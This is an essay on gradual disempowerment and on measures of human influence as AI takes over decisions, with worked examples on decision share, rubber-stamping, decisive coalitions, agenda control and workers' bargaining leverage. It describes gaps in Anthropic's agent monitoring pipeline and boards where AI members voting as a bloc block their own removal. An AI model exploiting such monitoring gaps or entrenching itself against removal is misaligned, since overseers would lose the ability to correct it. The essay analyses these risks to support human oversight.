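# Which measure of human influence could cross a threshold of lost control

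## Human influence, delegation and what counts as a threshold

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a takeover. Human influence is the degree to which events depend on what people want and do. Each replacement is a delegation, in which someone hands an AI system a decision or task that people used to handle, such as sorting job applications or pricing an insurance policy. Most delegations are easy to undo at first, and many leave everyone involved better off. The worry is that their combined effect could take people past a point after which they could not get their influence back.

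The term "gradual disempowerment" and the standard argument about it come from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes people want for two reasons. One is that people act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that firms and governments have needed human labour and thinking, so they could not neglect people for long without failing themselves. The paper notes that this dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI becomes a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, the dependence disappears, and with it a good part of the reason institutions serve people.

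Humans could lose influence without anyone intending it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner would rather keep her staff. A competitor buys robots that work all night for less money, customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner must automate or close. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure in government and culture, with each domain weakening the defences of the others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion. They conclude that the resulting disempowerment would be global and permanent, and could plausibly end in human extinction.

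Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the decline and omit the feedback that would slow it: political mobilisation, open conflict, and people's tendency to resist when they feel their freedom shrinking. On his account, the path could branch, reverse or change abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance and reply that pressure in one domain spills into the next, but this shows only why resistance would be difficult. Whether it would fail depends a good deal on when it comes, because people who resist late may no longer have jobs to walk out of or votes that matter.

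The claim that human influence declines and the claim that the decline is permanent therefore need separate support. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), permanent disempowerment requires humanity to lose both meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

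### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, a fall in human influence compared with that of AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, a fall in what people can command and bring about. Relative disempowerment can happen while people grow richer. In the extreme case of absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure their own subsistence.

People's absolute influence can grow while their relative influence shrinks. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the portion of output that people control falls from 90 per cent to 18 per cent. People now control twice as much output as before, but their share is a fifth of what it was. Someone who cares about living standards will call this a success, but it will look like a serious loss to anyone concerned with who steers the economy. They may add that the success is fragile, because whoever controls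 the other 82 per cent can outbid people for land and energy. Relative loss removes one of the protections against absolute loss, though it need not lead to it.

### The candidate measures

Writers on the subject have at least four things in mind when they say that human influence is shrinking.

Decision share is the fraction of decisions in a domain that AI makes, with decisions either counted equally or weighted by their stakes. Bargaining leverage is what others would lose if people withheld their work, taxes, service or consent. Take-back capacity is people's ability to resume a delegated function, with tolerable losses, before serious harm occurs. Power to reach goals is people's ability to decide what they want and get it, regardless of who or what does the work.

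The last of these is close to the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, where Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control comes in degrees, and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. If automated systems disrupt the food supply badly enough, people have lost control of something they care about, even though no machine has taken control.

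None of the four has become a standard. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, which the American research organisation RAND published in April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux report that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose metrics based on which groups can settle an outcome, and Kulveit and colleagues have suggested others. The search for thresholds is no further along. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding key tipping points among the research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set, and calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly even within the narrower field of military AI. Without an agreed way to locate a threshold, confident claims that one exists or is near are premature.

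### The shapes that erosion can take

Two questions about the decline are easy to run together. One is how it proceeds, and the other is whether anyone can reverse it.

Delegation can erode human influence continuously, with each small delegation reducing it slightly, or stepwise, with many delegations leaving it unchanged and a few causing it to drop. Stepwise erosion resembles a choir that loses several singers without the audience noticing, but can no longer perform half its repertoire once the last tenor leaves.

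A ratchet is a process that moves in only one direction, either continuously or in steps. In a strict ratchet, reversal is impossible. For example, if a grandmother dies without ever writing down her recipe, no amount of effort or money can bring it back. In a practical ratchet, reversal is possible but costs more than anyone will pay. Many cities that tore up their tram lines know how to lay new ones, but bought buses instead because new lines were too expensive.

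A system shows hysteresis when undoing a cause does not undo its effect. Suppose a café raises the price of coffee from £3 to £4, and a regular customer leaves and gets used to another café across the road. When the first café cuts its price back to £3, he stays where he is. It might take a price of £2 to bring him back. This differs from a ratchet, which cannot be reversed, because a low enough price could still bring him back.

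Researchers have begun to build these shapes into models of skill and AI use. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people choose between working with AI and working unaided, and those who rely on AI lose skill, which makes working unaided even less attractive. As the payoff from using AI rises, adoption jumps at a value of about 0.96. If the payoff then falls, adoption does not drop back until about 0.79. Between those two values, a population's history determines whether its adoption is high or low. When skills adjust quickly relative to the rate at which people switch, those who work unaided stay highly skilled, and the gap between the two values narrows and eventually vanishes.

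*The enrichment paradox* (2026) makes a stronger claim, which would amount to a strict ratchet. It models human capability *H* and the rate of delegation *D*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning is proportional to *H*(1 − *D*), because people learn from the tasks they still perform and learn faster the more they already know. When *H* reaches zero, learning stops, and even removing the AI completely restores no capability. However, the same analysis finds that capability grows from any positive level once delegation ends, so the ratchet is strict only when *H* is exactly zero. Above zero, people can recover their skills, but slowly. If skill regrows at about 20 per cent a year, climbing from 1 per cent of full capability to 10 per cent takes roughly twelve years, and many institutions would treat a delay that long as a permanent loss.

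That is closer to a practical ratchet, which *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes directly. It defines a "reversibility threshold" as the point beyond which institutions cannot rebuild human capacity through their normal processes, because doing so would take a larger and more sustained investment than any institution could justify when compared with using a highly capable AI. Where the threshold lies depends on how fast AI improves and how deep the delegation goes. A society could therefore cross it without delegating anything further, just because AI improved.

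These models are simplified, and none of them measures a real society. They show which assumptions produce a trap, and that fairly ordinary assumptions about practice and forgetting are enough to produce one.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

According to *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008), Morton Grodzins coined the term "tipping point" in 1957 for the proportion of non-white residents at which white residents began to leave an American neighbourhood. The term has since spread to epidemics of fashion, ecosystems and the climate, and its meaning has loosened. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, define a tipping point generically as a state in which a small change in a system's parameters can lead to a significant change in its properties. Definitions often add abruptness and irreversibility, they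 note, although a system can have one without the other.

A threshold in human influence can mean a jump in the measure itself. For example, if a bank that approves nearly all its loans by hand installs new software over a weekend, and AI makes 95 per cent of the decisions on Monday, anyone who tracks the figures will see the jump.

A threshold can also mean that the harm jumps while the measure changes smoothly. Suppose a party's share of the seats in a parliament falls from 55 per cent to 53, then 51, then 49. Each loss is the same size, but the last one takes away the party's majority and its power to pass a law alone. Someone who did not already know that half mattered would not see this in a plot of the party's share of seats.

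A threshold can also mean a point of no return, after which people can no longer get back to where they were. This point need not coincide with a jump in anything or, in systems whose conditions keep changing, with the passing of the critical value. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) shows for one class of mathematical models that the point of no return always comes later than the moment at which the old stable state would vanish if conditions stood still. The system takes time to respond, so a reversal within that interval can still work. If societies behave at all similarly, people would have a limited time to reverse course after crossing a critical level of dependence, and the length of that time would matter as much as the level.

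RAND's publications use "threshold" in more than one way. In the interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes a threshold at which AI has shaped all the options that people see. This is a value on a scale that people could reach gradually and perhaps retreat from. In their study, Boudreaux and Moon look for the point beyond which shifts in decision-making power could become irreversible. Evidence that a society has reached the first threshold would not show that it has reached the second.

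A measure of human influence can change steadily while passing a point of no return. Suppose twenty radiologists read all of a hospital's scans in equal shares. One retires each year and an AI system takes over that person's scans, so the AI's share rises by five percentage points a year. Suppose also that training a new radiologist takes three experienced ones. After seventeen years, three remain, the AI reads 85 per cent of the scans, and the hospital can still train successors. A year later, two remain, the AI reads 90 per cent, and the hospital can no longer train successors, although the eighteenth retirement changed the decision share by the same amount as the first. Patients may notice nothing for years, since the harm comes only if the software fails or the hospital wants to change course. If other hospitals still train radiologists, this one can hire from them, so the point of no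 return comes later and depends on whether the profession as a whole can still train new radiologists.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a formal model. A boundary separates the starting combinations of skill and reliance that lead to continued learning from those that lead to lasting skill loss. As AI becomes more capable, the boundary moves and more starting points lead to loss, "even as assistance appears beneficial for longer". Users therefore can't foresee the loss by looking only at the tool's current results.

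### Judging a single delegation

Anyone who has to approve or refuse a particular delegation faces the same questions on a smaller scale. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense, yet together they could leave no human really deciding anything. Whether a given decision looks sensible depends heavily on how human influence is measured.

Suppose an electricity company gives the night shift in its control room to an AI system and moves its six night controllers to other work. The change is too small to notice as a share of all decisions made in the region. The effect on bargaining leverage is larger, because the six controllers can no longer stop the power supply by walking out. Take-back capacity depends on who else knows how to restart the grid after a total blackout, which the other measures ignore. If the day staff know how, the company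 has lost little. But if only those six have ever done it, and nobody arranges for them to keep practising, the company may have lost an ability that would take years to rebuild. Measured by power to reach goals, the region is probably better off, with fewer faults and lower bills, until the system first fails.

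## The share of decisions made by AI

For the electricity company's night shift, the share of decisions made by AI was the least informative of the four measures. Many people still express their worry about AI in terms of this share. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) writes that "we are approaching a point" at which key decisions across global society could pass from people to machines.

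The case for counting decisions is mainly practical. An insurer's records can show which claims its software settled and which a person settled, so anyone with access to them can calculate AI's share without a theory of power. The figures can be compared from year to year, as long as nobody changes what counts as a decision. The share also rises early. In the radiology example, it goes up with the first retirement, years before the hospital can no longer train successors. A steady rise doesn't show whether people will lose control, but it gives them time to investigate.

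Kulveit and colleagues propose several similar metrics for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI are. Their political indicators include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

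A company would find it hard to report the fraction of major decisions made mainly by AI. Someone would have to judge how important each decision is, and whether a manager who approves an AI's recommendation has any real influence on the decision.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The most developed live example is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype released in September 2026 that estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its AI model Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had argued in June that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside AI companies.

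The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would spot a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

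Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By then, more than 90 per cent had reached AL3 or AL4, so roughly two-thirds of the work was collaboration. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Consistently overstating Claude's role would inflate both figures without changing the direction of the trend, but if the models gave higher ratings in August than they would have given the same work in February, they would show growth that never happened. The rise is probably too large to be explained entirely by such a shift, but outsiders have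 no independent rating to compare it with.

The size of the jump also depends on where the scale's cutoffs are. Suppose most of a class scores between 45 and 49 on a February exam with a pass mark of 50, and everyone scores five marks higher in August. Most of the class goes from failing to passing, though no student has improved much. Similarly, if many of Anthropic's tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them up to AL4 at once. A sudden rise in a share like this is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in who holds influence.

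The index also measures who does the work, and a person can hand over work while keeping the important choices. At AL4, a researcher still sets the task and supervises. If she asks Claude to find out why a training run slows down after two days, she has decided what to investigate and left Claude to make dozens of smaller decisions, such as which logs to read first. She has given up influence only if one of those smaller decisions could lead to a result she would have objected to.

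Anthropic's (2026) report on what it calls economic primitives extends this method from one company's engineers to Claude's customers. Claude answered questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how much autonomy people had given it, so it was again judging its own role.

Anthropic's later figures measure other things. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites the company's stock-market filing, which reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation into how Anthropic does its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models were improving about 1.9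 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role.

In the late summer of 2026, Claude wrote nine-tenths of Anthropic's code, led about a quarter of its research and development, and did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Each of these figures could appear in a headline as "the share of work AI does", but readers would learn very little from comparing one company's share of code with another's share of research.

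A company can quite easily observe what share of its own decisions AI makes, but the public sees only the figures it chooses to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Weighing decisions by their stakes

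Suppose a city council makes 10,000 decisions in a year, each weighted by its stakes. AI makes 9,000 routine decisions, such as renewing parking permits, with a weight of 1 each. People make the other 1,000, such as whether to close a school, with a weight of 50 each. AI then makes 90 per cent of the decisions but accounts for about 15 per cent of the total weight (9,000 of 59,000).

One figure can also rise much faster than the other. If the council hands half of the weighty decisions to AI the following year, AI's share by count rises from 90 per cent to 95, while its share by stakes rises from about 15 per cent to about 58. A councillor who follows only the count will see a small increase in the year when AI's share by stakes passes half.

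The weighted share would address this problem, but someone has to set the weights. Renewing a parking permit matters little to most residents but a lot to a nurse who has to park near her patients. The stakes also become clear only afterwards, as when a council officer approves a routine repair to a footbridge that later collapses. Officials who want to show that people are still in charge can also give more weight to the decisions people still make.

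It is also not always clear who made a decision. If a councillor writes a rule and software applies it to 9,000 permits, the councillor has arguably decided all 9,000, and counting them as AI decisions overstates AI's share. The measure can also understate that share. When software orders the posts in a social media feed, each choice matters almost nothing on its own, but millions of them together can affect what a town believes about its mayor. Weighing each choice separately and adding up the results would miss that effect.

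The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of value. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. That guess may be out of date for newer models. In METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, although people often misjudge their own productivity. Either way, the share is a count of lines or contributions, which gives little indication of which ones mattered.

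A more basic objection, made in a reader's comment on a Redwood Research post, is that the fraction of work done by AI leaves out how AI changes which work a company does. Suppose a law firm's partners write 100 contracts a year, and then AI lets the firm offer 900 simple ones to clients who could never have afforded a lawyer. AI's share of contracts rises from zero to 90 per cent, although the partners still write 100 a year.

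What counts as one decision matters just as much. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion decisions by the company's research and engineering agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. No workforce could make that many decisions in a month, so if each one counts as much as a director's choice of research programme, people already make almost none of Anthropic's decisions. However, METR looked at the same company and found that people were in control.

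### Rubber-stamping

An organisation can keep the formal share of decisions made by humans at 100 per cent by having a person approve each one. If that person approves them without checking, the real human share is close to zero.

Sometimes people have too little time to check the AI recommendations they approve. Suppose a benefits officer must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and each case file takes 20 minutes to read. However conscientious he is, he can read only 24 files, or 6 per cent, and must approve the rest on trust.

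Anthropic's engineers face a milder version of this problem. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Rai, and engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing AI's work. If an engineer used to review code for one hour a day and now does it for eight, each line gets less than a fifth of the time it used to. Claude also does some of the reviewing, which may catch more bugs but doesn't restore the engineer's share of the judgement.

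People also defer to software when they have time to check it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to 46 per cent. These are not estimates of how often doctors defer in ordinary practice, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers and a hospital would be unlikely to keep software that was wrong so often.

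People can also defer to a machine by failing to check for themselves. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to watch instruments and respond to events. Some of the students had an automated aid that usually prompted them. When the aid missed an event, those students responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid, even though both groups could read the same instruments.

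In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and the range of tasks the AI has authority over. The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a bank's loan officers overrode 5 per cent of recommendations two years ago and override 1 per cent today, the software may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking its recommendations.

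To tell these apart, the bank can test the officers with cases they ought to reject. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, proposes this method for exposing rubber-stamping. The bank might slip 50 plainly unsound applications, each with a recommendation to approve, into a month's work. If the officers reject 45 of them, the low override rate probably reflects good software. If they reject five, their review is a very weak check on the software. The mammography experiment used essentially this design.

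A commenter on the post thinks the test would catch many failures but expects it to concentrate on those that are easy to anticipate and set up. The test also leaves out the institution around the overseer. A bad loan can still go through if an officer who passes the test spots it but keeps quiet because he would be liable if he were wrong, or if he reports it and waits six weeks for an answer.

### Adoption that leaves people with more influence

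*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects mainly to measuring adoption in general, because many proposed metrics fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will be pleased that it does so much valuable work for them. Some people go further and hold that users influence every decision made by an AI agent that faithfully serves them.

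Boudreaux told RAND that he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he would be able to make, and that in many ways his agency has grown. Under any measure of decision share, those apps would count as a gain for AI. He also writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Without that habit, he might have less influence over the result, even though his share of the work would look much the same.

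The forum post suggests asking whether people can still predict what a system will do. For example, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power over a piece than someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result. The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, and adding interviews and other social research to the adoption figures. But people may not report a loss of agency if, as Boudreaux expects, it feels like a convenience or even a relief.

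A high share of decisions made by AI is a good reason to look at an organisation more closely, but it can't prove that anyone there has lost influence. Suppose two small charities both let AI draft all their grant applications. The director of the first reads every draft, changes what the charity asks for and spends the hours she saves with the people it serves. At the second, nobody could tell a funder what the charity has promised to do. Only the second charity has a problem, even though AI's share of the drafting is 100 per cent at both.

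### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux ask whose agreement settles a decision rather than who makes it. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into a single choice. The central idea here is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles an outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

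If three flatmates decide by majority vote whether to get a cat, any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition. All three together are also decisive, but not minimal, because any two could still decide the vote without the third.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. The flatmates have three minimal coalitions, each made up of two humans. If one flatmate moves out and the landlord's AI system takes over the vote, the first two metrics stay the same, but only one of the three minimal coalitions is still entirely human. A flatmate who wants a cat then needs only the AI system's support to get one.

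In their model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in the decision, as when a housing association cuts its allocations panel from nine people to three and lets software handle the simpler cases. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power, as the landlord's system did. Agenda control means AI has no vote but shapes which options reach the people who vote. A measure of decision share should register the first two easily, but it can miss agenda control completely because people still make every final choice.

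In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations can measure how far they are from this state. Boudreaux gives several reasons why a society that reached it might be unable to leave. The AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back. Removing them from all the structures they had become part of would be expensive and complicated, and people might by then lack the skills to take over.

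The formal condition also describes situations other than an AI takeover. Under a human dictator, the only minimal coalition is the dictator. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also has only one minimal coalition, the entire jury, yet every juror has a veto. Analysts need to consider the number of coalitions together with their size and membership to distinguish the dictator, the jury and the AI takeover, which is a good argument for using all three metrics.

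### A board with nine seats

A small board illustrates the difference between a share and control. Suppose nine human members are replaced one at a time by AI systems that always vote together, and a decision needs a simple majority of five votes. People can carry a decision on their own until AI systems hold five seats, after which only the AI systems can.

If decisions need six votes, people lose the ability to act alone sooner and AI gains it later. With four or five AI seats, neither side can pass a decision without at least one vote from the other. AI can act alone once it holds six seats.

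The table below adds two measures for the board that decides by simple majority. One is the number of minimal decisive coalitions, where the AI members join or leave a coalition as a bloc. The other, in the last column, is the chance that the board's decision matches the AI vote if each human member votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way.

| AI seats | AI share of seats | Who can act alone (five votes needed) | Who can act alone (six votes needed) | Minimal coalitions (five votes needed) | Outcome matches AI vote (five votes needed) |
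|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | People | People | 126 | – |
| 1 | 11% | People | People | 126 | 64% |
| 2 | 22% | People | People | 56 | 77% |
| 3 | 33% | People | People | 21 | 89% |
| 4 | 44% | People | Neither | 6 | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | AI | Neither | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 67% | AI | AI | 1 | 100% |

Each time an AI replaces a person in a voting body, AI's share of the seats rises by the same amount. The power to pass decisions without the other side's votes stays with humans for several replacements and then moves to AI, much as a party loses that power when it loses its majority.

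The number of minimal coalitions gives an earlier warning. It falls from 126 to six while people still hold the majority, then to one, Moon and Boudreaux's end state, when AI gains a fifth seat. With four AI seats, one of the six coalitions consists of all five people, and each of the other five combines the AI bloc with one person. People can still decide without AI in principle, but a single dissenter who sides with the AI bloc gives it a majority.

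In the last column, by contrast, a lone AI member has the same 64 per cent chance of being on the winning side as any member of an ordinary nine-person board. A second AI seat raises that chance by about 13 percentage points, while the fifth, which gives AI formal control, adds only three. On questions that divide people evenly, AI has most of its eventual influence well before it has a majority, and there is no sudden loss of human influence.

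The right picture depends on how united people are. On routine questions, people often disagree and the bloc usually wins. If all the people on the board want to remove the AI members, they can do so by majority vote when AI holds four seats, but not when it holds five. If removal needs six votes and the AI members may vote on it, people can no longer remove them once AI holds four seats. The higher voting requirement, which usually protects minorities, would then protect AI members who hold only 44 per cent of the seats.

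This assumes that the AI members vote together. Human voting blocs are rarely reliable, but *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a reason to expect more agreement among AI systems. A few companies and models are likely to dominate at first, so decisions that millions of people used to make may in effect come from a few sources. If the AI members in four of the nine seats run on the same model with similar instructions, treating them as a bloc seems reasonable. If they come from rival developers and serve different clients, they may split, and people could win votes that the table gives to AI.

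A count of decisions also doesn't show how many independent decision-makers there are. A thousand loan officers who each make a hundred decisions a year will make different mistakes, and an applicant whom one turns down can try another. If a single model makes all 100,000 decisions, an applicant can be turned down at every bank because of the same mistake. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* adds that such concentrated power may not be subject to the checks that apply to powerful people. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, and other elected bodies can restrain one, but the public may not know what an AI system did or why.

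### Agenda control

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options that AI has left out. Suppose software narrows 400 applications for one job to a shortlist of five, and a human panel interviews those five and chooses one. Measured by decision share, people made the hiring decision. The panel has no AI members, so any voting coalition on it is entirely human.

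The panel nevertheless did the smaller part of the choosing. Narrowing 400 candidates to one takes between eight and nine halvings. The software's shortlist of five accounts for a little over six of them, and the panel's choice for a little over two, or about 27 per cent of the total. The panel's part may still be more valuable if the five finalists differ greatly and most of the other 395 were plainly unsuitable. But if the software excludes everyone who took a career break, careful interviews will not correct this.

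Anthropic uses a filter of this kind to help oversee its own agents. According to Mint, one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that people see about one in every one to two million through this channel. Staff also supervise agents in their everyday work. People could not read all the transcripts, and those 50 may well be the right ones to review. But automated systems determine which cases reach the reviewers, who cannot discover a faulty ranking by reading the 50 more carefully.

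People have always worked from agendas that others set. A minister sees the papers that her private secretary selects, but she can ask another official what is missing. Newspaper editors leave out most of what happened, but readers can buy another newspaper. Agenda control by AI is more worrying when every source of alternatives uses the same AI system, or when nobody records what the system excluded.

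The coalition model can account for agenda control if the analyst asks what people could decide from the full set of options. The panel can appoint any of the five shortlisted candidates, but no group of its members can appoint one of the other 395 unless the rules let them call back a rejected candidate. A right to reopen the list, with a record of everyone on it, would therefore restore influence without changing anyone's vote. An employer could also check the software by having a person read 20 randomly chosen rejected applications each month.

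### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum should depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They also advise organisations to track the human composition of these coalitions over many years and to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

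Requiring human votes in every decisive coalition is a much stronger rule than reserving seats for humans. Suppose a law reserves three of a board's nine seats for people and leaves simple majority in place. AI can fill the other six seats and win every vote without breaking the law. If the law instead requires at least two human votes to pass any decision, AI can't act alone even with seven seats.

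That rule protects only a veto. With it, two people on a board with seven AI members can stop a new policy, but they can't pass one or end an arrangement that continues by default, such as a contract that renews each year unless the board votes to cancel it. To keep people able to change course, the board could let the two human members cancel such contracts without the AI members' votes, or have the contracts expire unless both people agree to renew them.

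Who the human voters are and how they vote also matters. If a company appoints the two human members and can dismiss them for causing delays, they will probably approve whatever it wants. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to design tests that show when an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the available options. RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments and companies could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. On the nine-seat board, an auditor could add a few proposals to the agenda that any attentive person would reject, and see whether either human member votes against them.

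## Bargaining leverage and the need for human labour

A veto held by two human board members works only while the company has some reason to respect it. One such reason is bargaining leverage, the loss people could cause by withholding their cooperation. People who think this measure matters most care less about who formally decides. A king who depends on his farmers' grain has to listen to them, whereas an elected government that needs nothing from its voters may eventually stop listening to them.

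### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make this case in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays. They argue that states, corporations and other powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A state funded by taxes collects more when its citizens are productive, so it has a reason to build schools and run honest courts. Technology companies that need scarce programmers offer them stock options, free meals and laundry service.

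AI that could do most people's jobs would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine compare the result to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Its rulers need enough people to extract and ship the oil but gain little from educating everyone else. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse. The "intelligence curse" is the same incentive applied to governments and companies that earn their money from AI. Drago and Laine expect it to be stronger than the resource curse because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human officials and soldiers, whom AI and robots could also replace.

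A common reply is that people will always want some jobs done by humans, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents will still want human teachers, but doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

They also suggest looking at where a state's revenue comes from to tell when the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If governments come to depend on taxing AI companies to anything like that extent, they will have much less to lose when their citizens stop earning.

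Rentier states do not all treat people alike, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite for this comparison, explain Oman's welfare state by the threat of revolt, which gave the sultan a reason to keep people content even though he didn't need most of their taxes.

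Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who buys off a revolt can go back to repression later, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues develop the second point. Even a totalitarian government, they argue, needs people to staff its security forces, so it can't do too much harm to their families, and it has to consider that officers might refuse orders. Democracies also depend on their citizens' voluntary compliance to collect most taxes and keep order. If AI takes over policing, administration and much of the economy, elections may continue while the government loses most of its practical reasons to care about the results.

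### A general strike in numbers

If an economy produces 100 with its workers and *m* without them, a general strike costs the ruler 100 − *m*. The workers demand a concession that would cost the ruler 30, such as a public health service. A ruler who cares only about costs grants it if the strike would cost more, which is the case when *m* is below 70.

Suppose machines improve steadily, so that *m* rises by one point a year. When *m* is 69, a strike would cost the ruler 31, and the workers keep their health service. Two years later a strike would cost only 29, and the ruler abolishes the service. The workers' leverage has fallen by the same small amount every year, but they lose the whole service at once, and they had no warning because it had not changed in the first 69 years. Anyone who tracked *m* could have foreseen the loss, but *m* is hard to observe because nobody runs an economy without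 workers to find out what it produces.

The ruler would abandon a concession that costs 60 when *m* reaches 40, but would keep one that costs 10 until *m* reaches 90. A society with hundreds of concessions, large and small, might therefore lose them one after another, and the overall decline could look gradual.

The example also shows that the share of work machines can do is a poor guide to workers' leverage on its own. If the economy grows until it produces 200 with workers and 140 without them, machines can still produce 70 per cent of the total, but a strike would now reduce output by 60, and the workers keep their health service. They lose this advantage if the cost of the service also doubles, which might happen if nurses' pay rises with everyone else's.

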